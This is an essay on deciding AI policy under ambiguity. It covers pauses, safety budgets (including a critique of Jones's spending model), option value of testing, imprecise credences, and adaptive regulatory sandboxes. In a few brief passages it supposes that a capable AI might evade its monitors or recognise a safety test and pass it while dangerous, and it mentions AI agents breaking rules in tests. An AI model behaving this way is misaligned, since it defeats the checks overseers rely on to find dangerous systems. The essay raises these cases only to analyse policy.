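*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay the day it appeared, though Hassabis added that the details still needed working out. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

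Anthropic has since taken two steps alone. One is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, a period it may lengthen over time (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Amodei's legislative proposal is still only an early outline. If a company produced a new model every three months and immediately used each one to develop the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 15%, and a 90-day wait would roughly double it.

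The other step is a delay in training Anthropic's next frontier model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, reports that the company moved the start from November to January 2027 and will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready by then. Amodei says no safety incident prompted the delay.

A cost of 1 would be much too high for a six-week delay. It equals a tenth of the benefit of building safely, or about four years of waiting in Bostrom's undiscounted model. Six weeks would cost about 0.03. If the whole industry waited that long and safety work removed risk at a rate of 10% a year, the delay would lower the risk by only 1.2% of its value. It would still be worthwhile if *p* was above about 1.2%, and both pooled estimates, 1.7% and 10.06%, are above that threshold. Maxmin would not favour the delay if it had any real prospect of backfiring. One company waiting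 alone would achieve less.

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a much stronger proposal in the US Congress. The bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. It has not become law. In early December Sanders again called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027. Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligence, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

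A permanent ban that worked would be closer to never building the technology than to pausing, but a ban that collapsed after a few years would be a pause, possibly one during which hardware and algorithms accumulated.

### Enforcement, rivals and reversibility

Careless companies may not obey a pause unless someone enforces it. Amodei compares outside evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also doubts that a company can restrain itself against its own interests, and notes that Amodei's concern did not lead Anthropic to postpone going public.

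Karpf's objection is strong against an industry-wide pause that relies on promises, but weaker against Anthropic's own delay, which doesn't need anyone else's compliance. Penalties would lower the top of the range for *k* by making reckless developers less likely to keep working. They would have to be very effective to satisfy maxmin, which favours the pause only if *k* is certain to be below 0.975. Minimax regret requires only that the middle of the range be below 0.975. Strict enforcement can also make the pause more harmful, since it may need the kind of surveillance that Bostrom fears.

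Rivals limit how long a pause can safely last. David Sacks, a former Trump official, has argued that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees, writing that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. If that lead is shorter than the extra year or two he hopes for, getting all of that time would require China's cooperation.

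Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to pause, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leading companies are only a few months apart. If safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, a three-month pause lowers *k* only to 0.974. If it halves the risk each year, as it might once researchers can study a finished system, the same pause lowers *k* to 0.84. A short lead is therefore worth much more once there is a finished system to study than it is earlier.

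An agreement between the US and China would make longer pauses possible. Bostrom suggests that both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest computing centres were idle. So far the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This could build trust, but it doesn't commit either country to slow down. If both sides kept to a treaty, *k* could be well below 1, but if one side cheated in secret, the less open country might build the most advanced AI.

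Reversibility may also lower the top of the range. If a government can end a pause as soon as it sees rivals pulling ahead, the pause might raise the risk by a tenth instead of a fifth. The largest regret of pausing would then fall from 9 to 5, and its worst expected value would rise from −39 to −35. That strengthens the case for pausing under minimax regret, but building is still the choice under maxmin because its worst expected value is −30.

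A fixed end date guards against a pause that lasts forever by default, but it may arrive before the safety work is done. Anthropic's delay, which has a January target and can be extended, is easy to reverse. A statutory ban is harder to reverse because Congress would have to act again, but this would also stop companies from abandoning the pause as soon as a rival appeared to move ahead.

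## How much to spend on safety

Whether or not a government pauses AI development, it has to decide how much to spend on making AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what share of GDP the United States should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. He treats this separately from his earlier question of whether the growth is worth the danger.

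### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

Jones starts with the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, divided by the size of that reduction. US agencies use about $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is two decades away, people could spread the payment over that time, at about 5% of GDP a year.

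The Covid-19 pandemic is a rough comparison. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their activity to avoid it. Jones finds this suggestive, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 is what complete safety would be worth, and nobody knows how to buy that, so the model needs an assumption about what money achieves. Society gives up some consumption for a number of years, ten in the baseline, and then faces a single chance of extinction. In the best budget, the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety. This implies that

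share of GDP spent / share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones considers a cautious figure, the answer is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

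Effectiveness changes as spending rises, so the full model describes how the risk responds to money:

risk after spending = *d* × [(1 − *f*) + *f* × (1 − *g*)^*y*].

Here *d* is the risk without spending, *f* is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, *g* is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove, and *y* is total spending in years of GDP. In the baseline, *d* is 1% and both *f* and *g* are one-half. Jones points out in his slides that spending a year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The optimal spending in the model is still 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

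That recommendation seems to come from a mismatch of units. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person. This would reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The plan therefore costs four times what it is worth by Jones's own measure. The model's equation expresses the value of life in single years of consumption but spending as a share of a ten-year block, so safety looks ten times as valuable as it should. The last column of the table shows his results recalculated with both in the same units.

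| Change to the baseline | Jones's result (share of GDP a year) | Same units throughout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0 |
| Future people count too | 29.5% | 4.9% |

The last row adds one future population the size of today's, with each newborn's life worth twice a 40-year-old's because a newborn has about twice as long to live. This addition is far smaller than the trillions of future lives that longtermists estimate, but it is enough to raise spending above zero.

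With consistent units, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the model's optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP a year. At 10%, it is 15.8%, the figure Jones reports for a risk of 1%.

Safety spending could still be worthwhile when the risk is 1%. The formula's zero depends on what a year's GDP would achieve, and nobody has evidence about that. The first projects could be much more effective than the formula implies, because funders can start with the most promising ones. Jones also says that it is easy to justify $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, and a simple calculation can check this without the formula. Over ten years, $100 billion a year comes to about $2,800 per American. With a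 life valued at $10 million, it is worth paying if it lowers the risk by about 0.03 percentage points. That is 3% of a 1% risk, about a quarter of the sceptics' 0.12%, and little more than a thousandth of the concerned group's 20%.

### How Jones handles uncertainty

Jones treats these inputs as uncertain, so he draws each one at random from a range, finds the best budget for that combination, and repeats this 10 million times. The risk ranges from 0% to 2%, the removable share from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, with every value in a range equally likely.

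| Version | Average best budget | Runs in which the best budget is zero | Runs in which it is at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only living people count | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Future people count too | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk between 0% and 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

These simulations use the same equation, so their budgets are also too high. Gilson (2026) reported Jones's conclusion as at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and quoted him saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That may well be true, but the simulations are weak evidence for it.

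Another problem with averaging the budgets is that Jones calculates the best budget in each run for someone who already knows the inputs, whereas a government has to choose one budget before it knows them. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. The best budget is zero in the first case and 23.2% in the second, for an average of 11.6%. But the benefit of a given budget is proportional to the risk, so only the mean risk matters, as in any one-off choice. A government choosing now should therefore act as if the risk were 1%, for which Jones's equation gives 15.8%.

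Jones's ranges are also precise credences about the inputs. A risk drawn evenly from 0% to 2% has a mean of 1%, and neither of his ranges extends to the concerned group's 20%. If his model, with consistent units, uses the two pooled estimates instead, it gives no spending for the geometric mean of odds (1.7%) and about 16% of GDP a year for the arithmetic mean (10.06%). How a government pools two forecasts could therefore affect its safety budget more than anything it learns about the value of life.

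### Safety spending in the running example

Suppose someone will build advanced AI, and a government can spend 0.5 on a programme that cuts *p* by a tenth. The expected values are

without the programme: 10 − 200*p*, and with it: 9.5 − 180*p*.

The programme gains 20*p* − 0.5, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 2.5%. At the sceptics' 0.12% it loses 0.48, and at the concerned group's 20% it gains 3.5.

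Maxmin favours the programme, as it favoured the earlier measure that halved *p*, because it raises the worst case from −30 to −26.5.

Now suppose the size of the cut is unknown and could be anything from nothing to a fifth, with an average of a tenth as before. If the size of the cut is independent of *p*, the programme's expected value doesn't change, but its worst case is now that *p* is 20% and the programme has no effect. The table compares the two situations. The smooth model again uses an 80% weight on the sceptics' estimate and the function φ(*x*) = −exp(−0.1*x*), and treats a cut of nothing and a cut of a fifth as equally likely.

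| Rule | Cut of a tenth | Cut between nothing and a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, arithmetic mean | Spend (−8.6 against −10.1) | Spend (no change) |
| Expected value, geometric mean of odds | Don't spend (6.4 against 6.6) | Don't spend (no change) |
| Maxmin | Spend (−26.5 against −30) | Don't spend (−30.5 against −30) |
| Minimax regret | Spend (largest regret 0.48 against 3.5) | Spend (0.5 against 7.5) |
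| Smooth model | Spend (−11.5 against −14.6) | Spend (−12.2 against −14.6) |
| Maximality | Either | Either |

A government using maxmin would reject a programme that could gain 7.5 in order to avoid wasting 0.5. This is harder to defend than rejecting a pause under the same rule, since a pause that backfires could lose 9. Under the smooth model, the programme is slightly less attractive when its effect is unclear, but still worth funding. A government that wants to be cautious about AI therefore has a reason to prefer the smooth model or minimax regret to maxmin when it sets a safety budget.

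Under maxmin, the government would fund the programme if it could be sure of a small effect. If *p* is 20%, removing 1.25% of the risk would repay the cost. Evidence that a safety method does at least a little good is therefore worth more under this rule than evidence that it might do a lot.

### Lowering the probability or limiting the loss

Insurance economists have studied how ambiguity aversion affects precautions in general. They distinguish self-insurance, which limits the loss from a bad event, from self-protection, which makes the event less likely. For a fire, sprinklers are self-insurance and safer wiring is self-protection.

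Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, use the smooth model to compare the two. They show that an ambiguity-averse person acts like someone who maximises expected value with a more pessimistic probability. The government in the running example shows how large the shift can be:

1. Its mean estimate is 4.1%, from a weight of 80% on 0.12% and 20% on 20%.
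2. The slope of φ measures how much a small improvement matters. It is about 53 times as steep at −30, the value of building when *p* is 20%, as at 9.76.
3. Multiplying each weight by the slope raises the concerned group's share from 20% to 93%.
4. The government therefore judges small safety programmes as if *p* were about 18.6%.

To cut *p* by a tenth, a government maximising expected value would pay up to 0.82, and the ambiguity-averse government up to about 3.7.

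Pessimism always makes self-insurance more attractive in this setting, because limiting a loss is worth more when the loss is more likely. Suppose that spending 0.5 on preparations made a catastrophe less harmful, raising its value from −190 to −170. The gain is again 20*p* − 0.5, the same as if the money had cut *p* by a tenth.

Self-protection is less straightforward. Alary and colleagues first consider a measure that lowers the probability of a loss by the same number of percentage points in every scenario. Cutting the risk of a house fire by one percentage point prevents the same expected loss whether the risk starts at 5% or 10%, so pessimism doesn't raise the benefit. But someone who thinks a fire is more likely also thinks they are more likely to end up poor and miss the money they spent on wiring. Ambiguity aversion therefore reduces spending, provided that people take fewer risks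 when they are poorer and that the loss leaves them poor enough. It reduces spending further if the measure works less well in the scenarios where a loss is most likely.

They contrast this with a result by Arthur Snow, who assumed that a measure removes the same fraction of the risk in every scenario. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk lowers a 20% risk by two percentage points but a 0.12% risk by only 0.012, so it does the most good where the risk is greatest. Under this assumption, ambiguity aversion increases spending. The programme in the running example fits Snow's assumption when its effect is known, which is why maxmin and the smooth model both support it.

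The house fire argument depends on the cost of a precaution hurting more after a loss, but governments pay for safety research years before any catastrophe has made them poorer. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* studies precautions that people pay for in advance and finds plausible conditions under which ambiguity aversion increases both insurance and prevention. One condition is ambiguity prudence, roughly the idea that ambiguity troubles people less as they become better off.

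### Ambiguity and the value of a life

After extinction, unlike after a house fire, nobody will be left to miss the money spent on safety. *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion* (Treich 2010) shows that ambiguity aversion raises the value of a statistical life if extra money is worth more to people when they are alive than when they are dead. The reason is that people who think they will probably die have less reason to save their money, so they will pay more for a given reduction in risk. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, pessimism about it lowers the value people place on the money they spend on safety. If it would leave many poor survivors, pessimism could raise that value, as in the house fire.

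The "dead anyway" effect, which makes people willing to pay more for safety when they are more likely to die, is usually small. If money is worthless to the dead, the value of a statistical life is inversely proportional to the chance of surviving. When a person's perceived risk rises from 4.1% to 18.6%, that value rises by only 18%, from $10 million to $11.8 million. Treich concludes from a numerical example that ambiguity aversion can't justify the large extra sums that environmental regulators seem to spend on ambiguous risks.

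The ambiguity-averse government is willing to pay 3.7 instead of 0.82 for a different reason. It expects the programme to remove a tenth of 18.6% instead of a tenth of 4.1%. If the programme removed a fixed number of percentage points, the increase in willingness to pay would vanish. An earlier version of Treich's paper, *The Value of a Statistical Life under Ambiguity Aversion* (2008), warns that ambiguity aversion can lower the benefit of self-protection as well as its cost, so the total effect on spending is unclear.

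Treich's result also compares an ambiguous risk with an unambiguous one. Safety programmes usually replace one ambiguous risk with another, and ambiguity aversion doesn't always raise the value of a life in that case. Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey note that people often seek ambiguity when a loss is unlikely, and the risk of death is usually small. A government that copied its citizens' attitudes to small risks might spend less on AI safety than one that maximised expected value.

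### What climate models suggest

In *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, Millner, Dietz and Heal (2012) measured the effect of ambiguity aversion on climate policy. They used 20 published probability distributions for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The distributions conflict, and nobody has an objective way to choose between them, so the economists weighted them equally and applied the smooth model.

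They compared business as usual with a policy designed to keep carbon dioxide below twice its pre-industrial level, and expressed the benefit as a percentage increase in consumption. The result depended on how much harm they assumed severe warming would do:

- **Mild damage.** Five degrees of warming costs 6.5% of GDP. Ambiguity aversion has a negligible effect on the value of the policy.
- **Steep damage.** Five degrees costs 25% of GDP, and the loss grows rapidly beyond that. Strong ambiguity aversion raises the value of the policy from about 20% to about 45%, if people hardly discount the future.

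The two assumptions agree about moderate warming, so the difference comes from the extreme cases. Millner and colleagues valued one fixed policy here and did not calculate the best amount of abatement. They do prove that, in general, the best amount rises with ambiguity aversion when extra abatement helps most under the models that predict the worst outcomes. One of their examples resembles the dispute over AI. The climate responds to emissions in one model but not in the other, where abatement is therefore a waste. Ambiguity aversion then favours more abatement.

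van der Ploeg (2017) carries out a similar exercise with a climate sceptic's model and a mainstream one. As the probability that the sceptics are right goes from zero to one, the peak warming under the best policy rises from 3.4 to 7 degrees. Ambiguity aversion makes the policy stricter, up to the maxmin policy in the extreme case.

Other calibrations find a much smaller effect from ambiguity aversion. In *Ambiguous tipping points*, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) find that it raises the best carbon tax "only by a small amount" when nobody knows how likely a tipping point is. In *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, Jensen and Traeger (2022) include learning about climate sensitivity and find that ambiguity aversion generally makes people more willing to invest in the future, but that the way warming translates into welfare can change the size of this effect and even reverse it.

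AI could fall outside this range in either direction. An AI catastrophe resembles the steep case because the loss is enormous, and estimates of its probability are further apart than most climate estimates. That suggests a larger effect, like the increase from 0.82 to 3.7. But economists have a fairly good idea of what abatement does, since lower emissions lead to less warming in mainstream climate models, though the amount varies. Millner and colleagues accept that the costs of abatement are ambiguous, which counts against it, but expect them to be small beside a climate disaster. With AI safety, the main ambiguity is about what the money achieves, and this can outweigh the ambiguity about the danger, as it does under maxmin. A government therefore can't use climate models to work out how much to adjust its AI safety budget, or even whether to raise or lower it.

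### Alignment research, resilience and monitoring

The theory is more useful for comparing kinds of safety work. At the sceptics' estimate, the expected loss is too small to justify a programme that costs 0.5, so the programme's value depends on how much it would help if the concerned group is right. If a government gives that group a 20% chance of being right, the programme must remove about 6% of the risk to be worth its cost in expected value.

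Alignment research is self-protection, and its effect is probably the most ambiguous of the three. A method that works well only if AI systems turn out to be easy to align would help least where the danger is greatest, and Alary and colleagues' result suggests that an ambiguity-averse government should spend less on it. Research aimed at the hard cases would help most where the danger is greatest. Two projects with the same average effect on *p* can therefore deserve different budgets, and funders should ask in which scenarios each one would help.

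Resilience includes vaccine stockpiles, stored food and power grids that can recover from cyberattacks. It is a form of self-insurance, which ambiguity aversion favours, and engineers can test much of it without knowing how advanced AI will behave. It can do little against an AI able to kill everyone, and is mainly useful against smaller disasters. Both AI experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel considered such disasters more likely than not by 2050, so the case for resilience depends less on the disputed probability of extinction.

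Monitoring can prevent a catastrophe if developers detect a dangerous system before it causes harm, and it may limit the damage if they detect the system during an attack. It helps most when systems misbehave, so its benefits should be greatest in the scenarios that worry the concerned group. But a very capable system might evade its monitors, in which case monitoring too would fail where the danger is greatest.

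A government can deal with some of this ambiguity by funding several kinds of work. Suppose alignment research costs 0.5 and would cut *p* by a fifth, but only if today's methods carry over to advanced AI. Monitoring costs the same and would cut *p* by a fifth only if they don't. Maxmin rejects each programme on its own because it might achieve nothing. If half the money buys half the effect, spending 0.25 on each guarantees a cut of a tenth, and maxmin accepts the pair. The mixture works for the same reason as the coin toss between black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn. The guarantee requires programmes that fail in different circumstances, so it would not hold if they all depended on the same assumption about AI.

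## How the choice changes as evidence arrives

Safety spending can buy information as well as protection. A government that expects to learn more has a reason to delay building advanced AI, because it can still build next year but can't reverse building it. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known "option value".

### When to wait for a test

Suppose a government can test an AI system before deciding whether to build it at full scale. A dangerous system fails the test with probability *r*, and a safe one passes with the same probability. Waiting for the result costs 1. If the government builds only after a pass, the expected value of waiting is

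10*r*(1 − *p*) − 190(1 − *r*)*p* − 1.

The first term counts the safe systems that pass, and the second counts the dangerous ones that slip through. (Unlike in Bostrom's timing model, the risk stays the same during the wait, and the government only learns more about it.)

| Chance of catastrophe | Best choice without the test | Waiting, test 70% reliable | Waiting, test 90% reliable | Reliability needed |
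|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Build (9.76) | 5.9 | 8.0 | No test is worth it |
| 1.7% | Build (6.6) | 4.9 | 7.5 | 83% |
| 5% | Either (0) | 2.8 | 6.6 | 55% |
| 10.06% | Never build (0) | −0.4 | 5.2 | 72% |
| 20% | Never build (0) | −6.8 | 2.4 | 85% |

Near the break-even probability, even a poor test is worth waiting for, because a little evidence can change the choice. At the sceptics' probability of 0.12%, a perfect test would prevent an expected loss of only 0.23, which is less than the test costs. At the concerned group's probability of 20%, a pass on a 70% reliable test would leave a risk of nearly 10%, so the government would still refuse to build.

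If the test were free, a government maximising expected value would never expect to lose by taking it. I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) explains the idea. The test lets the government pick the best option for each result instead of one option for all of them, and the government can still ignore the result.

A reliable test also helps a government that uses the whole interval from 0.12% to 20%. If the test is 90% reliable, waiting is worth at least 2.4 at every probability in the interval, so both maxmin and maximality rule out an immediate refusal to build. A pass would shrink the interval to between 0.01% and 2.7%, and every rule would then favour building. A failure would leave it between 1.1% and 69%, and maximality would still permit either building or refusing. A pass brings the whole interval below 5% only if the test is more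 than about 83% reliable.

### When evidence widens the interval

Evidence can also make a credence less precise, which philosophers call dilation. In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the 20 marbles are black and ten are white, but you don't know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn someone will draw from, and you can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is exactly 50%, so the bet is worth 1. If you then learn which urn the coin picked, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 100%.

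Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose two designs are equally likely to win the race to advanced AI, and a government knows that their average risk is 4% but not how the risk divides between them. Either one's risk could be anywhere from 0 to 8%. Planning to build whichever design wins is worth 2, but once one has won, building it is worth anywhere from −6 to 10.

A government following maxmin would then abandon its plan and refuse to build, whichever design had won. If it foresaw this, it would accept a loss of up to 2 to avoid learning the winner before it commits. A government using the smooth model, with the same ambiguity aversion as before and equal weight on the two extremes, would also drop the plan, because building is now only as good as getting −0.9 for certain. A government using minimax regret would keep the plan, because its largest regret is 6 if it builds and 10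 if it refuses.

Maximality permits either choice after the news. Bradley and Steele prove that a version of this rule sometimes permits paying to avoid free evidence but never requires it. They count this as a reason to prefer it to rules such as maxmin, which can require such a payment.

The philosopher Roger White thinks dilation shows that something is wrong with imprecise credences themselves. If you know that your credence will be wide whatever you learn, it seems that it should be wide already. In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares imprecise credences to a committee. In the AI example, members who think the first design is the dangerous one would treat its victory as bad news, and members who think it is the safe one would treat it as good news. Their estimates would move apart even though each member responded sensibly. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion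 Loss* that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories. Dilation therefore seems acceptable as a description of belief. The problem comes from applying a rule like maxmin afresh after each piece of news.

### When evidence doesn't move the interval

An interval can also stay the same after new evidence, which philosophers call inertia. If a credal set for some claim includes every probability from 0 to 100%, Bayes' theorem leaves 0 at 0 and 100% at 100%. The updated values in between still fill the gap, so no amount of ordinary evidence will narrow the interval.

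A government could avoid this by starting with a narrower set, but Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem is more general. It arises when the probabilities at the edges of the set don't respond to the evidence. Suppose the highest value of *p* in a government's set is 20%, and it comes from a view on which a dangerous AI would recognise a safety test and pass it as often as a safe one. Under that view, a pass is no evidence of safety, so the top of the interval stays at 20% after a hundred passes.

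One proposed remedy, called Alpha Cut, drops any probability function that made the evidence much less likely than the best-fitting function did. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, find that it can get stuck too. In one of their examples, a learner using Alpha Cut starts with no idea of a coin's bias and sees it land heads 200 times in a row. The learner's interval for the probability of heads on the next toss narrows to 75–100% after the first toss and never narrows further, whereas a simple precise learner reaches 99.5%.

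Alpha Cut wouldn't help with the AI test either, because the hundred passes were at least as likely under the view that dangerous systems pass tests as under its rivals. The government would need a different kind of evidence, such as results from tests that the system can't recognise.

### Precise and imprecise learners in simulations

Radzvilas and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner by having computer players bet on coins of unknown bias. In each game, a player saw four new tosses and then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstained. The stakes were chosen at random. Players played 1,000 games with the same coin and remembered earlier tosses. The five coins had chances of heads ranging from 10% to 90%.

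In a game of betting on coin tosses, a player called Stan had a precise credence in heads that started at 50% and quickly approached the observed frequency. The imprecise players started with sets of probabilities that ran from a strong bias towards heads to a strong bias towards tails, and they used nine decision rules. Stan earned more overall than any of them. Stan consistently beat them when the coins were strongly biased, and some matched Stan on the other coins but none did better. Stan was also the best at avoiding net losses, although people often recommend imprecise credences as the cautious choice. Players who abstained passed up winnings that would have covered their later losses.

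Peden and colleagues describe a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. After eight heads in nine tosses, Stan's credence in heads is 82%. The imprecise player's interval still runs from 8% to 98%, because the set includes an extreme view that is about as hard to shift as that of someone who has already seen 98 tails. At the stakes in this game, betting on heads gains 0.2 on average and betting on tails loses 0.2. Stan bets on heads, but the imprecise player, using a Hurwicz rule with three-quarters of the weight on the best case, bets on tails.

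Much of the gap therefore depends on how wide the starting set is. Peden and colleagues accept that a narrower set would do better, but it would no longer represent how little the player knows at the start. Coin tosses also favour fast learners, because the bias never changes and every game brings more feedback. We can't observe a thousand trials of an AI catastrophe, so the simulations are more relevant to frequent events, such as AI agents breaking rules in tests. A government could use precise credences for those events and an interval for catastrophe.

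### Research that leaves the sign open

DiGiovanni doubts that research will always help people with imprecise credences choose. Suppose you can't tell whether a pause would raise or lower the risk, so you study the parts of the question where progress is possible. If the answer still depends on the other parts, you may be as undecided as before, just as the extra signatures on the open letter left the choice open.

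We can check this with the earlier pause, which multiplied the risk by a factor *k* between 0.5 and 1.2. Suppose *k* is the product of two factors. Safety work during the pause multiplies the risk by between 0.5 and 1, and gains by reckless rivals multiply it by between 1 and 1.2. Researchers can measure the first factor, but nobody can narrow down the second.

| What researchers find about safety work | Range left for *k* | Effect of the pause on the risk |
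|---|---|---|
| It removes 40% of the risk | 0.6 to 0.72 | Lowers it |
| It removes 10% | 0.9 to 1.08 | Unclear |
| It removes nothing | 1 to 1.2 | Doesn't lower it |

Research settles whether the pause would raise or lower the risk if it shows that safety work removes more than about 17% of the risk, or none of it. DiGiovanni's claim is true for findings in between. If rivals' gains could double the risk, no finding could show that the pause would lower it. Before they start, researchers should therefore ask whether any possible result could outweigh the part they can't study.

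### A limit that moves with the evidence

Governments learn much of what they know about AI from the companies that build it, and those companies usually know more. The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask how to regulate a firm in this position. The November 2025 version of their model works as follows:

1. A firm develops a technology in steps that it can't undo. Each step does good if the technology is safe and harm if it is dangerous.
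2. The firm and the regulator start with the same probability of danger. Both learn as development continues, and the firm learns everything the regulator does and perhaps more.
3. The firm is less cautious than society, for instance because other people bear some of the harm or because it is racing competitors.
4. The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid further steps, depending on what it has learned so far. The firm then stops wherever suits it best.
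5. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how reckless it is, so it looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected value across all the possibilities.

The solution is an "adaptive sandbox", in which the firm pays no extra tax for going further until it reaches a limit it may not cross. The limit is where the regulator would stop if it ran the project itself with only its own information. The limit loosens when the regulator gets good news and tightens when the news is bad.

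The proof has two parts. First, no policy can guarantee more than the regulator would get by running the project itself, because the firm might have no private information. Second, the sandbox always achieves at least that much. If the firm continues to the limit, the result is the same as if the regulator had run the project. If the firm stops earlier, it has seen something bad enough to make it stop, and the regulator, being more cautious, would have wanted to stop too.

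Some other policies offer the same guarantee, including subsidies for continuing up to the limit. But a subsidy can keep a firm going after it has privately seen bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, whatever the firm learns, the sandbox does at least as well as any of these policies that doesn't switch back and forth between taxing and rewarding progress. They also show that the regulator has no incentive to drop the sandbox midway, so it avoids the problem that arose for maxmin with the two AI designs.

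### Weak optimism

The hard limit is meant to prevent what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. A dangerous technology may cause no trouble for a while, and each period without trouble is real evidence that it is safe. So the firm can become confident enough to continue long before society should want it to.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Society's break-even probability is 5%, but the firm's is 12% because the firm would bear only part of the harm. In each quarter of testing, a dangerous system has a 50% chance of producing a warning, and a safe system never produces one.

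| Quarters without a warning | Chance of catastrophe | Firm wants to build | Building has positive value for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | No | No |
| 1 | 11.1% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 5.9% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 3.0% | Yes | Yes |

The firm builds after one quarter without a warning. At the start, this plan has an expected value of −11 for society, with an 80% chance of gaining 10, a 10% chance of losing 190, and a 10% chance that a warning stops the firm. Without any testing, the firm wouldn't have built and the value would have been 0. One quarter of testing therefore lowers the expected value, although the firm has made no mistake in its reasoning. If the government forbade building until three quarters had passed without a warning, the expected value would be about 3.3.

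Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard limit, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad if the possible harm grows fast enough compared with the benefit. In one example, the curvature of society's utility, γ, is 2. As the technology becomes more powerful, the worst-case loss under a simple tax levels off if the firm's γ is 1.6, but grows without bound if it is 1.4.

The guarantee depends on the firm being less cautious than society. A firm that feared lawsuits might stop development while society still wanted it to continue, so the regulator could no longer assume that an early stop reflected good judgement. The regulator must also be able to measure how far development has gone and enforce the limit, which it can't do with a rival abroad. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave international coordination for later work.

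A more important assumption for the dispute about AI is that the regulator starts with a precise probability of danger, *p*. The regulator considers the worst case over how the firm learns and how reckless it is, but not over *p*. A regulator that started from 0.12% would set a much looser limit than one that started from 20%. Koh and Sanguanmoo say their results are about the form of regulation, not where the limit should be. The model therefore gives a reason to prefer limits to taxes, but someone still has to choose between the two groups' estimates or find a rule for handling both.

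### Building capacity and deferring heavier rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and prepare to regulate well if regulation becomes necessary. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what its benefits and risks will be, that it will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments need years to build the necessary expertise.

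Their measures include reporting rules, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security at AI companies and hiring more technical staff. They expect these to cost companies very little. They say one abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send the government an email every few months.

They also want rules that officials can update quickly. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that threshold would have required a new law. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind one of the best reasoning models of the time.

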